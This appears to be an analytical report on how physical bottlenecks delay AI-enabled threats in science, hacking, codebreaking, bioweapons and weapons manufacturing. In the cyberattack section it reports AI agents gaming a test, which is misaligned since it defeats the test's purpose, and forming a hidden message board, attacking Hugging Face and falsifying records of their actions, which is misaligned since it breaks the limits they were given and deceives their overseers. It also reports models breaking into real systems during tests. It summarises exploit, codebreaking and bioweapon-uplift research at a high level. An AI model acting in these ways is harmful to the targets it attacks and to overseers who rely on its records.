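Some scientists already see the slow steps becoming more important. *AI in Science* (2026), by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. That is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, so spending all of it on more of the same work would raise output by about a fifth.

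*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44 percent of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Checking AI's output also takes time. Of the scientists who save time by using AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. The work involved varies by field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out whether AI predicted its function correctly. Checking is a new human task, so even when AI takes over a large part of a project, people can have more to do than the tasks left on the original list.

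The survey fits Jones's model, but it is weak evidence of how long any delay would last. It recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it relied on their own impressions. A longer backlog could also have several causes. AI may be producing more bad ideas, in which case little is lost by leaving them untested. A laboratory may lack staff or equipment, which money could fix. Or the experiments may take a long time. A backlog doesn't have to slow discovery, since a laboratory that runs the same number of experiments can make more discoveries if AI helps it choose the best ones.

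Scientists also don't yet use AI evenly across their work. 新智元 reports that data collection takes up 28.6 percent of their time but accounts for only 11.5 percent of research conversations with Claude. Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing make up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. The gains so far may be small partly because of where scientists use AI, and they could grow quickly if AI became useful for the remaining tasks.

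### What to measure

Jones proposes estimating his three quantities separately for each field. Researchers would choose an outcome, list the tasks that lead to it, and compare how reliably and cheaply AI and people do each one. He suggests following the example of PaperBench, a test that breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 individually graded tasks. The best AI in the original 2025 study scored 21 percent. To estimate θ, researchers could increase or reduce the effort on particular tasks and measure how much the final result changes.

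Each task's share of research should reflect what it costs when people do it, because a simple count would give a ten-minute task as much weight as a ten-month one. The average quality of AI's work can also mislead. An exam candidate can get a tenth of the questions wrong and still pass, but, as Jones points out, a rocket would fail if its designers made errors at that rate.

The answer also depends on which outcome is being forecast. The rate of progress across all of chemistry is a poor guide to how long it would take to make one particular compound, and making a crude version of a weapon may require only a few of the tasks needed for a refined one. Forecasters also need to know how much work is left. If everything necessary is already known, the field's future rate of discovery doesn't affect the delay.

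Forecasters could use Jones's measurements to predict how much AI would speed up the remaining work. To predict a date, they would also have to find the longest chain of steps that depend on one another, the minimum time each step takes, and how many times researchers would have to repeat the chain. The minimum times are the easiest to find, since experimenters already know how long a culture takes to grow or a material takes to age. The number of repetitions is much harder to predict. Past projects show how many attempts human researchers needed, but a more capable AI might learn enough from each failure to need only a few.

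## How long is the delay for cyberattacks and codebreaking?

Few steps in hacking or codebreaking take a fixed amount of time. An attacker can often copy the target program onto his own computer, test an idea in seconds and try again thousands of times, without waiting for anything to grow or arrive. The delay between automating AI research and gaining dangerous capabilities should therefore be shortest here, and may be close to zero. For one part of hacking there was no delay, because AI became very good at it before it could take over AI research.

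### Mythos and the negative interval

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that someone could misuse, and an *exploit* is a program that does so. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* points out that the work of turning a vulnerability into an exploit has always slowed attackers. It also slowed AI until the spring of 2026. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), but it could almost never turn one into a working exploit by itself.

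Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In a second test, on about a thousand open-source projects, the researchers graded the worst failure each model could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, and Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

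Using the model also took little money or expertise. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen problems, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the new abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. AI research requires the same skills, so a company trying to automate it is likely to produce an AI that is good at hacking along the way. Hacking also gives an AI unusually clear feedback. Standard tools can confirm whether a program has mishandled its memory, so the model can check whether a flaw is real without human help.

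Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1 percent of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision in March 2026, the month before the announcement. METR found that AI research was still not automated in October. The delay for writing exploits is therefore negative. If AI takes over the last of the research at the end of 2027, the ability to write exploits will have arrived about twenty months before that. Anyone who waits for research to be automated before starting to protect computer networks will start too late.

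Chan and colleagues think society gets more time to respond if AI becomes superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so in general. That is true for later dangers, but the early arrival of hacking ability leaves less time to prepare for hacking.

Criminals also don't get a hacking ability as soon as one company develops it. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, which it later expanded to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, as Defense One (2026) reported in June. This head start was short, because by August, according to Defense One (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had introduced a growing number of models with similar abilities. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers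 would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Much of the remaining delay for attackers therefore depends on how well developers control access to their models and on what governments require developers to do.

### From a flaw to real harm

A working exploit is not enough to cause a disaster, because the attacker also needs access to a system that has the flaw. In the tests on open-source software, Mythos Preview had the program and its source code, but someone attacking a hospital from outside may not know which programs it runs or how its staff have set them up.

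The exploit also has to work reliably, and many flaws are less useful than they sound. The old flaw in OpenBSD lets an attacker crash a machine, which can be serious, but not take it over. Mythos Preview found another flaw in software that isolates a cloud service's customers from one another, but could not build a working exploit for it. Well-defended programs have several layers of protection, so one flaw may not be enough. In one case, the model had to combine four flaws to break out of a web browser and into the computer running it.

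Attacking a whole country is also harder than attacking one company. To disable hospitals nationwide, an attacker would have to break into many different networks and keep them down while staff tried to restore them from backups. AI makes this much easier, since a separate copy can work on each target. But each break-in gives defenders another chance to notice the attack, disconnect machines and warn others. The interval for a national catastrophe could therefore be positive even though the interval for writing exploits is negative.

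In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed how quickly AI can deal with some of these obstacles. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, an agent started a message board inside a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and about 700 of them took part. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

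The attack came less than three days after the first message, and no human directed it. The agents divided the work and did things none of them could have done alone. They also studied how to falsify the records of their actions. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner.

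The agents' judgement was much worse than their technique. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks. They didn't use the codes because they believed the scoring system would check how they had got them. OpenAI had built no such check, so the agents attacked Hugging Face to solve a problem that didn't exist. METR's account is limited because its investigators relied heavily on AI to read the enormous transcripts, and their data left out a small part of the activity.

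Other companies have had incidents like OpenAI's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Researchers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. The break-ins are good evidence that AI can attack real organisations, and not just copies of programs in a laboratory, though whether AI could use such break-ins to escape human control is a separate question.

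The evidence about the best-protected targets is weaker. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no government agency has confirmed this. Warner also left out the most important detail, which is what access Mythos started with. The NSA had been using the model in its own "red teams", which test systems by attacking them. A red team that starts inside a network skips the first obstacle an outsider would face.

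In June, the intelligence agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, warned that the timeline for AI-powered attacks "is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. More than a hundred companies gave a similar warning in a letter in August, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. Some of those companies sell the AI models they recommend for defence, so their letter is weaker evidence than the incidents themselves.

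### When a mathematical result becomes an attack

Codebreaking depends even less on the physical world, because a new attack can begin as pure mathematics. Much of the internet's security relies on RSA, an encryption method that fails if someone can find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. Much of the rest relies on a different hard problem, involving *elliptic curves*. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so the American standards agency, NIST, has approved *post-quantum* methods that rely on other mathematics, some of it involving regular grids of points called lattices.

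In September 2026, people using AI agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number. Eric Lu factored RSA-260, which is 862 bits long, on 3 September. The previous record had stood since February 2020, according to Gudipati's *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. The advance was more in engineering than in mathematics. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used machines that would otherwise have been idle.

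Longer keys still take a great deal of computing to break. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook rates an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying every possible 74-bit key. By the usual formula for the best publicly known method, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number. Weis thinks many organisations that own data centres full of graphics chips could break a key of this length. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes more than 30 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number. AI that only programs the known method better will not reduce the work enough, so an attacker would need a much better method or a quantum computer.

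AI has started to find better attacks on other kinds of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that Mythos Preview found. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing documents, and took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other speeds up an attack on AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key, but only on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Both are advances in research, but criminals can't use them because HAWK was only a candidate and nobody relies on seven-round AES.

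On 30 November, Anthropic published further results, which concerned lattices. Johnson (2026) describes them in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* as theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum methods, too small to justify abandoning either. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

The more worrying findings are secret. On 2 December, the NSA and two other government offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The offices judged that these were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, the companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics,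 so they have always existed, and they are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods private.

Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the government has said which standards are affected, or whether the findings break them or only weaken them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what experts have guessed or heard. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone may have found a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from other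 people.

Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve is thought to take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. If someone found a way to do it in 2<sup>100</sup> steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken and rightly want to replace it. But the attack would take about 67 million times as much work as factoring RSA-260, and an attacker with enough computing power to carry it out would still have to intercept the messages he wanted to read.

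Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This is only mildly reassuring, because the people who have the evidence are not publishing it. The two companies' plans for their own systems may be more informative. They had planned to finish moving to post-quantum encryption several years from now, but have brought that forward to the first half of 2027. They would be unlikely to accept so much disruption if they were sure that a practical attack was a decade away. They may be more worried about what the next few models will add to the present findings than about the findings themselves.

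### Why repairs take longer

Attackers need only one way in, so defenders have to fix every important system. After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, tell the software's maintainers, write and test a fix, and get users to install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found. The model could find flaws much faster than people could deal with them, but the search was only weeks old, so the figure doesn't show how many would stay unpatched.

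Part of the delay was deliberate. Anthropic paid security professionals to check the most serious reports before passing them on, to avoid overloading maintainers. It also promised to publish the details it had withheld within 135 days of reporting each flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August, and by that month other developers had models with similar abilities. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for flaws that were already known but not yet widely patched. Users who are slow to install updates are therefore in more danger than they used to be.

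Defence can be automated too, and Chan and colleagues think that in largely digital fields attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them, so AI could probably take over much of the checking. Carlini and colleagues also point to *fuzzers*, tools that feed a program random data until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but they became a standard way to protect open-source software. Anthropic also expects AI to write new software with far fewer flaws. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the August letter called the time before attackers catch up the "defenders' window".

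The argument is convincing for a web browser, which its maker can fix and update on millions of computers within days. It is much weaker for a water treatment plant, where someone has to test the new software on old equipment and choose a time to shut the system down. AI can write the fix in minutes, but the plant's managers won't install it any sooner. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, but they warn that the transition could be tumultuous, and attackers could do their damage during it.

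Encryption takes even longer to replace than ordinary software, because a computer can use a new method only if the machine at the other end supports it too. NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) lists what has to change: network protocols, software libraries, specialised hardware, the systems that certify people's keys, and the applications that depend on all of these. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), federal agencies had until 2030 to change how their computers agree on secret keys and until 2031 to change digital signatures, and NIST would disallow the old methods only after 2035.

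Little more than five weeks after the report came out, that timetable was already out of date. Soghoian reports that NIST will soon release a more aggressive one. He fears a rushed version of the Y2K upgrades, without the years of planning and testing, and expects it to cost more and take down some important systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, stresses being able to switch encryption methods quickly, because nobody can be sure that AI won't break the new ones.

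We don't know how much AI can shorten the job. Anthropic and OpenAI know what the weaknesses are, have some of the best AI models to help with the work, and are in a hurry. They still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027, although their most critical systems will be ready earlier. An ordinary bank or hospital will probably take much longer.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that there could be no better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world is already replacing its old encryption methods and can test the new ones before depending on them. He makes an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that encryption could be built on.

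Even replacing vulnerable encryption quickly would be too late to protect some secrets. The NSA warns, in an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. If a spy records a diplomat's encrypted message in 2026 and someone finds a practical attack on that encryption in 2030, the spy will be able to read the message even if the diplomat has since switched to stronger encryption.

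## How much do laboratory work and materials delay biological weapons?

Unlike a hacker, someone making a biological weapon has to work with living material, which takes time to grow and spoils easily. The work often fails for no obvious reason. It requires a laboratory, equipment, materials and practical experience. If they make something dangerous, they still have to test it, produce enough of it and find a way to spread it.

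AI can already provide much of the underlying science, so people disagree mainly about how long it would take to get the materials and do the laboratory work. That depends on whether a beginner, a trained biologist or a government is doing it.

### What failed programmes lacked

Much of a biologist's skill is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people find hard to put into words and usually pick up through practice. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology with plumbing and surgery, because beginners learn all three by working beside somebody experienced. A beginner may read that a sample should be handled gently, but how gently depends on the sample, the equipment and even the temperature of the room. A beginner who gets it wrong may take weeks to find out why, or never find out.

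Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that weapons programmes have struggled mainly because they lacked practical know-how and could not coordinate many kinds of work, and much less because they lacked technology. In one of her examples, a Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments and tests.

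A good AI adviser might have filled the gaps that the visitors filled, saving up to two years. It would have shortened the other three years only if it reduced the number of attempts needed to get the process right. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would doubt even the first saving. Some know-how is unconscious, so nobody could write it down for an AI to learn from. Some belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

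Secrecy makes biological weapons harder to develop. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found the same obstacles in the smaller programmes of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and argued that hiding a programme restricts how knowledge spreads within it. Even the threat of an inspection has led programmes to stop work, move equipment and destroy records.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. According to Olvera, the cult made mistakes at several stages because its experts had no experience with those particular steps. A reader of her article objected that the cult was freakishly incompetent and that another group might not be.

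In these cases, money and written instructions were not enough. The cases are less informative about the future, because none of these groups had an adviser that could answer questions at any hour. The Soviet factory also succeeded in the end, so the need for tacit knowledge may only delay a determined state.

### How many people could do it already?

Specialists disagree greatly about how many people already have the necessary skills and facilities. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports two rough estimates of how many Americans could misuse published viral genomes.

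Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic life scientists and doctoral students. He estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 of them have both the laboratory skills and the equipment, and that about a third of those could work out the method from published research. That leaves 6,000 to 10,000 people, or as many as 30,000 once he includes people at private companies.

Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network started with a larger group, 400,000 to 700,000 people, but ended with only 40 to 70. He assumed that one person in ten has the knowledge for the hardest step, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that only one person in a hundred could use a laboratory unsupervised for the hundreds of days the project would take. The two men mainly disagreed about how difficult the hardest step is and whether colleagues would notice somebody working at night.

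Under their assumptions, if AI gave everyone the missing knowledge, Montague's figure would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700 people, and Sharkey's would roughly triple. AI advice would not provide the equipment or remove the colleagues.

Neither estimate accounts for how many of these people want to hurt anyone. Since the 1980s there has been only one fatal bioterrorist attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, and Olvera thinks this is partly because biological weapons are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and a bomb is cheaper and more predictable. So the rarity of attacks is weak evidence of how long a willing and capable group would need.

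### Novices with and without AI

Researchers measure AI's contribution as *uplift*, which is how much more people achieve with AI than similar people do without it. Beginners get a large uplift on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems from eight tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the AI models often scored higher on their own.

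The results in a real laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off.

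Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. People with AI did get further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

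The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and the participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But the participants had only eight weeks, while an attacker might have years.

Forecasters, who usually underestimate AI, overestimated it this time. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions of the results from 77 people. The median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off, with medians of 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it.

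AI's inability to teach hands-on skills is only part of the reason the novices failed, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. One of the core tasks began with planning that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 AI users as having got an important part of this planning right, but the notebooks show that only 29 went on to try a plan that could have worked. Bad advice from the AI was often the reason the others did not. Of the 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

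Sixty of the AI users got far enough to request materials. If all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 people would have completed this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. But it still suggests that better advice alone could have made a large difference. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better, which matters because novices tend to ask them.

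The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its last weeks. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of the same model on 9 November. Fable has biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found it highly capable on biology tests but found no "distinct step change" from earlier models.

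Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with models like these. After learning the 2025 results, Parry's forecasters expected 7 percent of AI users to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis, which gives a reason to expect higher success rates.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they saw the results. When asked to imagine that a new trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, they put the risk at 0.7 percent. They apparently think other barriers would remain even if AI made laboratory success five times as likely.

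### People who already have some training

Some laboratory skills take much less time to learn than others. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people who find tacit knowledge reassuring treat them all as one great obstacle. They estimate how long each kind takes to acquire:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
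| Carrying out a procedure correctly and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an unfamiliar failure | Years |

They also think that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells successfully, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it supposedly depends on tacit knowledge. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, so people can learn individual techniques quickly and still be unable to finish a project.

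If these times are about right, learning judgement causes a much longer delay than learning manual skill. That is worrying, because AI is much more likely to replace judgement than manual skill. Someone with a biology degree and a capable AI might then skip most of the years that expertise normally takes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that people without expertise can't tell when the AI is wrong, and that even experts would have to check its advice in the laboratory.

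Tests of recent models support both sides. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it isn't certain that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage, but treats the model as though it could. The company judges that the model can't replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

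Biology experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model the top score. Mythos 5.1 sometimes presented guesses as figures, made errors of a factor of ten or more, and dismissed real obstacles until users challenged it. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others built them into their plans. AI currently seems to be a more useful adviser to people who already have some knowledge.

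In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams with a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher. But the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is good evidence that AI can help a general biologist plan like a specialist. Nobody had to carry out the plans, so the exercise doesn't show whether AI can also help a general biologist match a specialist in the laboratory.

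MCNAIR, in a review of Anthropic's decision, points out that much of it may depend on the opinions of fewer than ten experts. Anthropic had also found the decision about the previous model, Mythos 5, much less clear than earlier ones. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", even though the model fell short of the company's threshold for new weapons.

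AI may therefore make trained people dangerous first, but most laboratory trials have studied novices, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. Developers do watch for trained users. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September, of scientists who used Claude for worrying biological research before the company blocked them.

### States

A government has few of the problems that stop a lone attacker, because it can pay for a laboratory, hire specialists and give them years to fail and learn. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with a biosecurity researcher, says the US State Department believes Russia, Iran and North Korea are all pursuing biological weapons. For a state that already has a working programme, the delay for known weapons is zero, because it can make them without AI.

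AI could help states more with designing new weapons. Olvera cautions that weapons based on engineered pathogens remain unproven and may not be feasible. A design that looks good on a computer may fail in living things, so a programme would have to make each candidate, test it and try again, though a large state could test many independent designs at once.

States also have reasons not to use such weapons. A contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it, and a government that vaccinated its own people first would reveal its plans. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on an analysis that concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state. A laboratory bottleneck that delays an individual for years may therefore provide little protection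 against a government.

### Can machines replace the skilled hands?

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* concludes that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". It predicts that AI will replace some of the experience that used to take decades to acquire, and that better design tools will reduce the number of experiments a programme needs. It also raises concerns about people misusing their access to legitimate laboratories and about gaps in suppliers' checks on DNA orders.

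Automation could remove the need for manual skill. Drug companies already run robotic laboratories that handle samples precisely. But Olvera explains that experts have to set up each system for a particular job and recalibrate it for the next, so a novice could not use one as a general-purpose assistant. Even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI trained on thousands of experiments, could eventually change this.

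AI developers are testing how well their models can help with laboratory work. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 tasks, published in November 2026, that test whether AI can interpret raw results from routine experiments. These results are often more ambiguous than the tidy images in scientific papers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulation that measured how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself using harmless organisms. Because the project was simulated, the model did not have to deal with a contaminated sample or a badly calibrated machine unless the designers had included one.

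Outside companies can already do part of the physical work, such as making DNA to order. An attacker would have to do the rest himself, because no legitimate laboratory would knowingly do it for him. Olvera notes that this assumes automated laboratories are properly regulated, and that the rules for them do not exist yet.

If general-purpose automated laboratories become common, they could abruptly shorten the time an attacker needs to carry out the laboratory work, because access to a machine might replace years of practice. But the company running the machine could see every order, whereas nobody can inspect what a skilled biologist does by hand in a private laboratory. The remaining delay would then depend largely on how carefully these companies checked their customers and whether attackers could buy similar machines.

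### Why vaccines are slower than viruses

If somebody released a contagious virus, physical bottlenecks would then slow the defenders more than the attacker. A virus copies itself inside each person it infects, and those people carry it to others. But factories have to make every dose of a vaccine, and people have to deliver and inject each one.

Suppose doctors notice an outbreak when 1,000 people have been infected, and the total doubles every week. It passes a million ten weeks later and 32 million five weeks after that. A country of 300 million people that gives ten million doses a week needs 30 weeks to give everybody one dose, even if it has the vaccine on the first day. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another. But if the doctors had noticed this one at 125 infections instead of 1,000, they would have had three more weeks to respond before it reached any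 given size.

AI can help most with designing a vaccine, which is already the fast part. In 2020, scientists designed the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within days or weeks, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. An AI that could design a perfect vaccine instantly would have saved little of that time unless people had trusted it enough to shorten the trials.

The Belfer Center criticises health systems for often noticing a threat only after it has begun to spread. It recommends looking for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater, air and patients' samples, and securing, before an emergency, enough capacity to make mRNA vaccines. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is exploring small automated factories that could make doses close to an outbreak, though people would still have to give the injections.

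The asymmetry is much weaker for weapons that don't spread from person to person, because the number of victims stops growing once the exposure ends. Defenders also don't have to wait for a vaccine, since masks, cleaner indoor air and isolating infected people can slow many respiratory viruses, including new ones. Governments can buy masks and improve ventilation while attackers are still struggling with laboratory work.

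## How long would factories, robots and scarce materials delay new weapons?

Somebody has to build every missile, aircraft and drone, whereas a virus copies itself. Engineers have to test prototypes, factories need custom tools, suppliers have to deliver thousands of parts, and soldiers have to learn to use the finished weapon. AI could produce a brilliant design in an afternoon, but most of this work would remain.

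### From a design to an arsenal

In the spring of 1941, Ford began building a factory at Willow Run, Michigan, to make the B-24 bomber, which had first flown in 1939. Ford had a working design and plenty of government money, and it knew more about mass production than almost anyone. Yet it didn't complete its first bomber there until the autumn of 1942, and the factory didn't reach a rate of one an hour until 1944. Ford had to make thousands of special tools, train tens of thousands of workers and keep up with changes to the design. A superhuman engineer could have prevented many mistakes, but it would still have taken time to put up the building and get the machines and aluminium.

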